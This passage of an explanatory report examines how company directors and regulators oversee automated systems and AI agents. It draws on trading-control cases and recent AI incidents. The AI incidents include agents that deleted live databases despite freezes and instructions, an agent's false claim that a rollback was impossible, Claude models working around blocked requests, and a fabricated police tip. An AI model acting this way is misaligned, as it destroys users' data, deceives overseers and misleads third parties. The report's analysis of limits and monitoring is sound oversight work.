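| Agents send 0.8% of refunds to the wrong customer, up from 0.5% | Probably not | Wasted money is a business risk |
| Agents are charging customers a fee that the company's lawyers consider illegal | Probably | The company is breaking the law and the directors know how |
| A regulator has sent three letters about "automated systems" | Probably not | The directors do not know what conduct the letters concern |
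| Agents still have more access than they need after two years of corrective work | Probably not | Managers are working on the problem |

The answer about the regulator's letters shows a weakness in the test. Any competent director would ask what the letters were about, but a director is safer not asking, because the answer may create a duty to act. A plaintiff could argue that deliberately avoiding the answer is bad faith, though that would be hard to prove.

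The manufacturer whose procurement agent drove its only foundry out of business would have suffered a business loss, so its directors would almost certainly owe nothing, even if they had never asked what the agent was doing. Zurn cited a 2022 decision in which the judge noted that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for a failure to monitor business risk.

Courts have mostly declined to hold directors liable for cyberattacks. Troutman's *Delaware Court of Chancery Highlights Seriousness of Cybersecurity Concerns* (2021) recounts the court's dismissal that year of a suit over a hack that exposed the data of 500 million Marriott guests. The law firm Sidley draws a similar lesson from a case about the investment firm B. Riley, in which the court held that the duty concerns a company's own compliance, not the detection of outsiders' misconduct. If a stranger plants text in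 an email and tricks an agent into paying a false invoice, the directors could cite both cases. The cases would help them less if the agent broke the law without an outsider's help. Their position would also weaken if a statute required particular controls on agents, because failing to install them would then break the law.

Architectural constraints do not satisfy the duty by themselves. A payment system that blocks large refunds protects the company's money but gives its directors no information. Boeing had the FAA's approval for the 737 MAX, and Zurn held that this was no substitute for monitoring by the board. By the same reasoning, directors who approved a set of hard limits and never asked about them again could be liable if agents ran something mission critical, such as trading at a brokerage. The remedy is inexpensive because the systems that enforce the limits can also count the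 requests they block, the approvals staff grant and any changes to the limits. Managers can then report those figures each quarter. Debevoise's reading of the 2026 case suggests recording four things about each serious risk: what it is, what causes it, who is responsible for it and what that person is doing about it.

### Signs that the monitoring is failing

A company with thousands of agents will probably use software to watch them, and that software can also fail. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, a post on Oxford's law blog, law professor Pierluigi Matera accepts that directors cannot consciously ignore an alert that never appears. But he argues that evidence of a failing monitor is itself a warning, which he calls a "second-order" red flag. His examples include worsening accuracy, an alert count that stays the same for no clear reason, and results that conflict with reports from whistleblowers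 or regulators.

Suppose the retailer's monitoring software flags about 60 suspicious refunds a day. Over six months, refunds double and complaints triple, but the software still flags about 60 a day. No single alert is alarming, but the unchanged total suggests that the software is missing suspicious refunds. On Matera's argument, directors who see these figures together have been warned and must find out more.

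This argument is convincing as a guide to good practice but less secure as a prediction about liability. Under the 2026 Boeing test, a warning must relate closely to the harm that follows. "The monitor may be broken" is compatible with many kinds of harm, so a court might well treat it as a general risk. The argument is stronger if the complaints describe the illegal conduct that the monitor missed, or if a judge follows the Regions Bank case and considers the warnings together. The 2021 ruling also supports it. Boeing's managers knew of safety problems that never reached the board, and Zurn treated this as evidence that the board had no proper reporting system. A court might infer the same about the retailer's board if the company's engineers knew that the monitor was failing and had no way of telling the directors.

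### Officers and the limits of delegation

A company's officers, its senior executives, are closer to the agents than its directors are. In the *McDonald's* case (2023) the Court of Chancery held that officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas. Matera takes this to mean that those in charge of technology, compliance or risk must pass credible warnings upwards, though he notes that the extension remains debated. Sharma wants companies to name an executive as accountable for their agents, and that executive would probably owe this duty.

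Enforcing it is harder, since a claim against an officer also belongs to the company. In both Boeing cases Zurn dismissed the claims against officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to decide on them. This can change in a bankruptcy. According to Potter Anderson's *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner et al*, in 2025 McCormick allowed a bankruptcy administrator to proceed with oversight claims against former directors and officers of the drug maker Teligent, which had received numerous warning letters from its regulator.

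Directors may delegate a great deal. In 2011 Boeing's board gave its then chief executive full authority to set the 737 MAX's specifications, build it and deliver it without coming back for approval. Zurn objected that the board had left safety to managers' discretion with no system for checking on it, but she did not hold that the delegation was unlawful in itself. She reasoned that a working system entitles directors to believe that their subordinates are using delegated powers properly, as long as no warning arrives. This helps define the reasonable extent to which the Barings case lets directors trust subordinates, and it applies to software at least as well as to people.

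In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) expects the duties that govern managers' discretion to matter less as machines take over decisions that can be computed. If he is right, directors will have fewer decisions of their own to defend, but they will still need to know what the machines are doing. Delaware's statute protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and outside experts. It is unclear how far this covers an agent's report on its own work, since an agent is neither an employee nor an expert in the ordinary sense. Relying on a manager's report about the agent is safer, provided that directors periodically review whether their reliance on it is reasonable, as Matera advises.

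A board cannot delegate some of its powers to an agent. The statute requires every director to be a natural person, and only directors can sit on a committee that exercises the board's powers. An agent could find a merger partner, negotiate the price and draft the agreement, but the directors would have to approve the merger themselves.

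## Automated trading at Knight Capital and Citigroup: limits checked before each order

Delaware's courts ask whether directors tried in good faith to oversee their company, and they largely leave the choice of controls to the company. Financial regulators, by contrast, require specific controls on automated trading, in which software decides details such as an order's timing, price and quantity. Since 2011 US brokers have had to check orders against hard limits before the orders reach an exchange, and the European Union and the UK have similar rules. These rules probably provide the longest record of legally required limits on software that acts without a person approving each step.

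Unlike an AI agent, the software in these cases followed fixed rules, performed one kind of action and could not be misled by a stranger's email. But it was comparably fast and similarly prone to repeating a mistake thousands of times before anyone had read the first record. The same remedy also applies to agents, because a limit placed between the software and the exchange works the same way whatever produced the order.

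An AI agent's actions are harder to check than trading orders. An order is little more than a share, a price and a quantity, so a computer can check it in a fraction of a second. An AI agent may send emails, edit records and agree contracts through a dozen tools, and no single number measures the harm it could do. It may also try another method when a limit stops it, which a program with fixed rules will not do unless someone programmed it to.

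### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that handled about 10% of trading in US listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, described Knight's failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The fault was in a router called SMARS, which split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges.

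SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter had kept Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the software and did not retest Power Peg, which could still be switched on but would no longer stop when the parent order was filled. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to begin on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

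Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were already filled, but it did not send this information to SMARS.

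From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30 or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Technicians then looked for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and Power Peg started on those as well. In about 45 minutes Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. It unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of the other 74, and it lost over $460 million on these positions. This also affected other investors,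 because in 37 of the stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

Knight's unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit on its gross position (everything bought plus everything sold short). But Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders, so the software kept sending them even as the position grew to more than 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff saw positions building up in the account when the market opened, but their monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades had happened, did not show the limits, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones were coming from. People supervised the system throughout, but this made little difference. Knight already knew how to build an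 automatic control, because one trading group elsewhere in the firm had strategies that shut down when they breached a profit-and-loss limit.

### The four steps of Rule 15c3-5

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. Rule 15c3-5 covers brokers with direct access to an exchange. Its text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), sets out the following steps:

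1. Before an order leaves, the broker's controls must compare it with credit and capital thresholds fixed in advance, and reject it if it would take either the customer or the whole firm over them. The controls must also reject orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates.
2. The broker must keep these checks under its own "direct and exclusive control". It may hand certain regulatory checks, though not the financial ones, to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but it remains responsible for them.
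3. At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, following written procedures, and deal promptly with any problems.
4. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

The rule's thresholds apply to totals. This matters because Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of single orders would have let them all through. A firm-wide threshold would have caught them, and so would a comparison of the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it, which the SEC gave as an example of a control Knight lacked.

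The requirement of direct control is aimed partly at brokers that depend on other companies' software. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, faults some firms for relying on vendors' tools without understanding how they worked, or for letting a trading venue set their financial thresholds. A company whose AI agents run on another firm's model could likewise keep its payment limits in systems it controls.

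In its reviews, Knight's compliance staff listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm satisfied the rule. They did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used data from a disaster recovery test to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether others could also send bad orders.

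The chief executive's certificate of March 2012 was also defective, because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule instead of stating that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements first. Correct wording would not have stopped Power Peg, because neither they nor the chief executive had examined the router's weakness. Any yearly statement on controls could be signed with a similar weakness unexamined, including the declaration that boards are now expected to make under the UK's corporate governance code.

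Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, less than 3% of what the accident had cost. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### A bound on the loss

Suppose that a piece of software takes at most *r* actions a second, that each can lose at most *l* dollars, and that stopping it takes *T* seconds. It can take no more than *r × T* actions before it stops, so:

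**worst loss = *r × l × T***

Under a cumulative cap, a separate system keeps a running total and rejects any action that could push the total loss above *C* dollars. The worst loss is then the smaller of *r × l × T* and *C*. Once the cap applies, the worst loss no longer depends on how fast the software acts or how slowly people respond.

Knight lost $460 million on 4 million trades in 2,700 seconds, an average of about 1,480 trades a second and $115 a trade. These averages come from the event and were not limits known beforehand, but they help show what would have changed the outcome. A reviewer who looked at one trade would hardly have worried about so small a loss, yet every minute of delay cost about $10 million.

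Knight's own limit was on positions, but it is easy to convert into a limit on losses. The loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion gross position. That position grew by roughly $2.5 million a second.

| What stops the trading | Time until it stops | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, as happened | 45 minutes | $460 million |
| Staff who disconnect the router sooner | 10 minutes | $100 million |
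| A hard limit of $200 million on the gross position | 81 seconds | $14 million |
| The existing $2 million limit, made hard | Under 1 second | $140,000 |

The table assumes a steady pace and a constant percentage loss. But the pace probably rose once Power Peg was running on more servers, and a small position is easier to sell without moving the price, so the losses in the lower rows would probably have been smaller than shown. A hard limit of $2 million might have been too tight, since the account routinely held trades that Knight's systems had yet to match to an order. But even a $200 million limit would have avoided about 97% of the loss.

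Such a cap must count actions under way as well as completed ones. The SEC criticised position limits elsewhere at Knight because they did not count orders that had been sent but not yet executed. A fast system can send thousands of orders before the first results come back, so a cap that counts only completed trades will stop it too late.

Without a cap on total refunds, the online retailer would lose $8 million a day if all 40,000 of its AI agents' daily actions were wrongful refunds of $200, even though each refund would be within the limit for a single refund. The calculation is less useful when nobody can put a dollar figure on *l*, as with a deleted customer record or an unlawful email. The company can still limit the damage by capping the number of deletions or emails per hour.

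### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A person made the original mistake at Citigroup's London trading arm, but the case is a good one for comparing hard limits with soft ones because both applied to the same order. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK financial markets, describes the case in its *Final Notice* (2024). The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of banks and large investment firms, describes it in a separate *Final Notice* (2024).

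A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's order. The order system accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. To confirm the size, the trader checked one field, which showed −58,000,000 and looked right. That field depended on a price feed that was not working, and the system had substituted a price of minus 1. Other fields on the screen showed the true total.

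At 08:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were for hard limits and the rest for soft ones. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without reading the list. A second window showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
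|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits on single orders blocked some | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected others because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended most of the rest after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| The remainder stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

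Hard limits removed more than half the basket's value without relying on anybody's attention, while the soft limits, which produced over 600 of the warnings, removed nothing. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes an earlier incident on the same desk, in November 2020, when a trader closed a warning that turned out to matter. That trader said the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. People learn to dismiss a warning that appears on ordinary days, and a manager who must approve hundreds of an AI agent's requests is in much the same position.

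A hard limit on total value would have stopped the entire basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, but nobody had extended it to London, which had only a soft limit of $100 million. That limit's warning, at the bottom of the list, was that the system could not value the basket because it lacked market data. A hard limit therefore has to reject whatever it cannot value, because otherwise a broken data feed will disable it.

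Eleven days later Citigroup gave London a hard limit of $4 billion, the level used in New York. That is 69 times what the trader had meant to sell, so an order with one extra zero would not trigger it. A much lower limit would block genuine orders, because the client's order that morning was worth over $1 billion. For mistakes between $100 million and $4 billion, the bank still depends on its other controls and on people reading warnings.

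Two teams were supposed to be watching. The team that normally monitored the desk's orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48, six minutes before the trader typed in the wrong figure. The covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them. It was busy with clients asking why the market was falling. Software had filtered out 226 of the second team's 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

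The trader noticed the problem first, on a risk screen at 09:07, and cancelled the orders at 09:10:30 after several attempts. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million, and an index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%. The damage could have been far worse if the trader had not chosen an algorithm that spread sales over the rest of the day. It sold about $100 million a minute, less than 1% of the orders it had received. Traders use such algorithms to get a better price, but here the slow pace also gave the trader time to cancel the orders.

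### Limits that staff loosened or switched off

One automatic control suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had set the threshold at 5%, then raised it to 15% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed the threshold again until after the error two years later. During the error, the control suspended only eight orders. FINRA expects brokers to make sure that thresholds return to their earlier values after temporary changes. An expiry date on each change would do this automatically.

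Elsewhere in the firm, traders in equity derivatives made about 985 changes to a maximum value in their quoting system between January 2020 and February 2021, 31 of them increases. The firm's policy required a risk committee to approve such changes, but the traders did not know this and could edit the value themselves, so in practice it was a soft limit.

A third control stopped working without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off some checks in its order router because another system already performed them. A software bug also disabled the check for duplicate orders. In May the router began sending about 600 orders a second for a single share, and it generated more than a million before staff cancelled the instruction. The disabled check could not alert Citigroup, so it was the exchange that spotted the problem. Matera warns of a similar failure, in which a lack of alerts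 from a monitor looks like good news. A company can guard against this by regularly submitting a forbidden action as a test and confirming that the limit rejects it.

Internal auditors and the regulator had told the firm about many of these weaknesses. In August 2020 the auditors reported that nobody was monitoring how traders in the region overrode soft limits, including in the system that later accepted the $444 billion basket. They warned that bad orders might disrupt the market. In November they rated only 61% of the controls they tested in that line of business as effective. The Prudential Regulation Authority told the firm in 2019, 2020 and 2021 that its controls fell short.

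Citigroup worked on the problem throughout and fixed a significant majority of the issues its own reviewers had raised. That effort would probably protect directors from an oversight claim under the test Zurn used to dismiss the second Boeing suit. The regulators still fined the company £33.9 million and £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority considered the failings "all the more egregious" because of the earlier warnings.

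### European rules on kill functions and yearly reviews

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK kept after leaving the European Union, requires a firm to set limits before it deploys a trading algorithm. These limits cover the value and number of orders, the positions the algorithm may build up and the markets it may use. The firm must also be able to cancel any or all of its outstanding orders immediately in an emergency, an ability called "kill functionality".

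The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, calls this ability essential in *Kill functionality* (2017). A kill switch shortens *T* in the loss bound, but only after somebody has noticed the problem and decided to act. It cannot undo completed trades. Knight's technicians had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and with a kill switch they would still have had to make that decision.

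Each firm must also assess its own systems every year. The risk management function leads the assessment, internal auditors review it if the firm has them, and senior management approves the result. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) asks firms to state whether they comply with each article of the regulation.

The briefing also distinguishes hard from soft limits more strictly than Citigroup did. Firms must have hard limits, while soft ones are strongly recommended. A block that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as hard, and traders must not be able to get round it by splitting an order. This last condition matters especially for AI agents, which may try a smaller payment when a large one fails. For soft limits, ESMA recommends that overriding a warning should take some effort, such as retyping the order's details. Retyping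 them would have given the Citigroup trader a second chance to use the right box.

ESMA applies this regulation and the EU law behind it to trading algorithms that use AI, although neither specifically mentions AI. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, and it expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

Compliance with the basic requirement now seems good, at least among specialists. In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. It also found weaknesses in governance. Some firms had not clearly established who was responsible for the controls, and some gave their boards no information about the deployment of algorithms. Directors without that information could be unaware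 of a software change like the one that started Knight's losses, even if their firm's limits were sound.

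## Agents that acted in live systems: the Replit deletion and Anthropic's 2026 disclosures

Securities rules specify which limits brokers must put between their software and an exchange, but a company that lets an AI agent edit a database or use websites mostly has to choose the limits itself. In 2025 and 2026, agents at several companies changed live data or contacted real organisations when nobody wanted them to. In the best-documented cases, the agents were working under written instructions meant to prevent harm, but the systems around them did not block the action.

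### Replit, July 2025

Replit runs an online service on which customers build software by telling an AI agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using the service in July 2025. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. He had also told the agent always to show him proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025). The agent deleted his live database anyway, and Lemkin made this public on 18 July.

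Software companies usually separate the production system that customers use from a development copy, where mistakes are harmless. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases only after the incident. Lemkin's agent could therefore reach live data that it didn't need for its work, which least privilege would have prevented.

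Lemkin's freeze was a soft limit because it existed only as text that the agent processed. Nothing in the database checked whether a freeze was on. Replit could have made it a hard limit by restricting the agent to read-only access to the database until the freeze ended, so that any delete command would have failed.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had "panicked" and, according to Tom's Hardware, rated the damage 95 out of 100. These replies are poor evidence of the cause. A language model asked to explain an action writes a plausible explanation, which need not match the process that produced the action. The agent also claimed that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one and later wrote that it had worked, though Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, listed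 database changes among the things a rollback reverses. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover. A company in his position should rely on logs and documentation over the agent's account.

Masad called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. Besides separating the databases, Replit improved its rollback system and developed a planning-only mode that lets customers discuss changes with the agent without putting live code at risk. That mode enforces a freeze if Replit's software disables the agent's editing tools, rather than just telling the agent not to change the code. Masad expected separate databases to prevent such deletions "categorically", but nine months later an agent at another company deleted a live database while working in a test environment.

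### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software to car rental firms for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Jer Crane, describes how the company lost its production database on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when its login details did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the live database. The agent had written instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

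The agent could do this because it had found a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. According to a summary on bubbles.town, someone had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete production storage. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* also blames tokens with broad permissions, and adds that Railway carried out the deletion on a single command, without asking for confirmation. Unlike Lemkin, PocketOS had separate test and live systems, but one credential worked in both, so the separation did not protect the live system once the agent had that credential.

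Backups widened the difference between the two cases. Lemkin had a usable rollback, but Railway kept PocketOS's backups on the same volume as the live data, so the command that deleted the database also deleted the backups, within nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the resulting outage at 30 hours. PocketOS started rebuilding its records by hand. Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data, but Tom's Hardware reports that it had recovered it by 27 April, apparently in full.

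Crane blamed Railway's systems more than the model. He had an interest in blaming his suppliers, but the order of blame seems right, because a narrower token or a backup stored elsewhere would have contained the damage whatever the model did. PocketOS itself could have kept a recent backup with another provider and kept the token out of files the agent could read, as the sandboxes in some coding tools do.

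A confirmation step would have helped only if the request went to a person. An agent that has decided to delete a volume can answer "are you sure?" as easily as it issued the command. To be effective, the confirmation has to come through a channel the agent cannot use, such as a manager's phone.

Railway responded by extending an existing policy that delays deletions by 48 hours, giving the customer time to cancel. This suits agents well because they can keep working while the deletion is pending.

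### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes how Claude models ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms and reached data they were not supposed to have during tests and internal work. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of the behaviour was what Anthropic calls "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given. A company therefore has to check what an agent did after a request was blocked, because the agent may have tried another way.

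The best-known case involved a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had set to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, one of those pages was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The agent wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The agent left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

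Anthropic's instructions had forbidden the agent to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). So this agent, unlike the ones at Replit and PocketOS, arguably broke no rule. A list of forbidden actions permits anything its author forgot to include. For a test on strangers' websites, a list of permitted actions is better, even though it blocks useful actions that nobody thought to include. The missing constraint was a browser that could load pages but not submit forms. If a test needs forms, the company can run it on copies of websites in a sandbox.

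Philadelphia police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and alerted the department on 7 October. (Anthropic's report gives 8 October, when its technical review was complete.) Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and nine more to alert the department, 81 in all. The department called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Faster reporting would have shortened the delay by about a week, whereas a check on outgoing forms could have prevented it entirely.

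The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam in the police website's records and never reached the centre that vets tips. The department found no breach of its systems. Anthropic could not have counted on the recipient to screen out the tip, and a more convincing message might have taken up days of detectives' time or misled a victim's family.

Anthropic's report also covers forms that a model submitted to a government website when it should have stopped before the last step. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) identifies them as 20 incomplete visa applications, which reached the State Department in May and August after practice environments failed to load. Anthropic has not named the agency, so the number and the department rest on Cross's article, a weaker source. If the account is right, the test needed a rule to end it whenever the practice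 site was unavailable. Citigroup's order system had a similar gap, because a limit let through the basket of shares when it could not value it.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic found most of these cases by reviewing transcripts, the records of what its models wrote and did. It had begun this review in July with more serious incidents, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In four security tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The instructions for those tests described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and nobody had confirmed that the separation between test and live systems worked.

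Anthropic's first search, which relied on an AI agent, covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these in August while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluation group, and found the fourth incident, from January, among them.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. At two minutes each, reading them all would take about 8,000 people a year. Software first picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no further case as serious as the first four. Anthropic looked for milder cases only afterwards, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*.

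The search supports the view that speed does not prevent a later audit, because ten weeks later Anthropic could still establish exactly what its agent had written to the police. But the results of such a search depend heavily on what the searchers look for and whether they have all the records. Rijo notes that the October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of test runs in which they occurred, so outsiders cannot tell whether such behaviour is rare. The review is still going on.

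Anthropic has shut down the process that produced the tip and suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is moving internal agents onto centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It is also changing its training, though it acknowledges that training alone is not yet enough. In Anthropic's tests, new software blocked every case in the report, but that is the least it should do, since the next unwanted action may look different. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier tool that stops a model from escaping a test environment or using internet access it should not have. That tool would probably have let the form through, because the agent that wrote to the police had internet access by design.

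The suspension has a drawback, because Anthropic had given some tests live access on purpose, to grade Claude on real tasks, and Claude may behave differently in a closed copy of the web. The suspension also covers only Anthropic's own evaluations, so a company that runs Claude as an agent on the open web still needs its own limits.

### Which actions a company can undo

| Incident | Missing constraint | Who noticed, and how soon | Could anyone undo it? |
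|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | Separate databases and an enforced freeze | Lemkin; the interval is unclear | Yes, from an earlier version |
| PocketOS deletion | A narrow token, a person's consent and backups kept elsewhere | PocketOS, within a day | Yes, but only the provider could, and it took about three days |
| Tip to Philadelphia police | A block on submitting forms | Anthropic, after 72 days | No, though the recipient had marked it as spam |
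| Unauthorised access in January 2026 | A working block on internet access | Anthropic, after about seven months | No |

Whether an action is reversible depends partly on the action and partly on the systems around the agent. Deleting a database is permanent if its backups are deleted too. Even when recovery is possible, someone has to notice the mistake before the time for reversing it runs out. Suppose an agent at the online retailer wrongly deletes customer records at 5 p.m. on a Friday, and staff notice at 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later. A 48-hour hold on deletions would have expired, but with a seven-day hold staff could still recover the records. A board can therefore ask how long the company can reverse each kind of deletion and how long staff usually take to notice a mistake. The first period should be comfortably longer than the second. Longer holds use more storage, though, and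 can complicate a customer's request to have personal data erased.

Nobody can take back a message once the recipient has read it. The retailer could hold its agents' outgoing emails for ten minutes, but the delay helps only if software or a person checks them in that time. An approval gate seems worth the wait for messages to the police, a regulator or a court, where a false statement can do serious damage, and there should be few enough of these messages for staff to read them properly.

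Keeping test and live systems apart protects live data while an agent writes and tests software, but it doesn't help with an agent that issues refunds, which does its whole job in the live system. For that kind of agent, the company has to depend on narrow access, caps and reversible actions.

### What is known of the boards' part

No published account describes what the boards of Replit, SaaStr or PocketOS did, or shows whether any director had asked before the incidents what the agents could access. The founders and chief executives spoke for their companies.

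It is also not publicly known when Anthropic's directors learned of the police tip, or whether they helped decide to suspend internet access. An unusual body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, helps choose the company's directors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the Trust can demand an outside audit of Anthropic's regular risk reports but had not asked for one. That power concerns the risk reports, so it reveals little about how the Trust or the board dealt with the October cases.

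Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent verification, Bot Mutiny reports. The White House told AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), and an accord followed.

Boards of other companies could use Anthropic's dates as a model and require managers to report, for every serious incident, when the agent acted, when someone noticed and when the company told the people affected. If detection took much longer than notification, as it did in Philadelphia, the company should improve its monitoring and hard limits before it rewrites its notification procedure.

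## Approval prompts and enforced boundaries in Claude Code and CaMeL

A person who had to approve each command could have prevented the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, but only if they read the command first. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally relied on such approvals, and Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how users respond to them. The company later added boundaries that work without the user's attention, and then software that approves or refuses actions for the user. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL, a stricter boundary that controls what an agent can do with text written by strangers.

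### How people answer permission prompts

Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer, where it can edit files, run commands and use the network. At first, it could read files freely but had to ask before doing almost anything else. Anthropic's engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that users approved about 93% of these requests. Within weeks of the launch, Anthropic noticed "approval fatigue", in which people pay less attention to each request as they receive more of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the approval rate at 97%.

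Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. An experiment in the August post is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the result while promoting an alternative to prompts. But low stakes alone would not explain why refusals became rarer as sessions went on.

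Near-universal approval is weak evidence of oversight. Suppose that reviewers approve 97% of harmless commands and, like the testers, 86.4% of dangerous ones. A harmless command is then only 1.12 times as likely to be approved as a dangerous one, so an approval is almost no evidence that the command was safe. Directors could therefore learn very little from a log that accurately records a manager's approval of every action.

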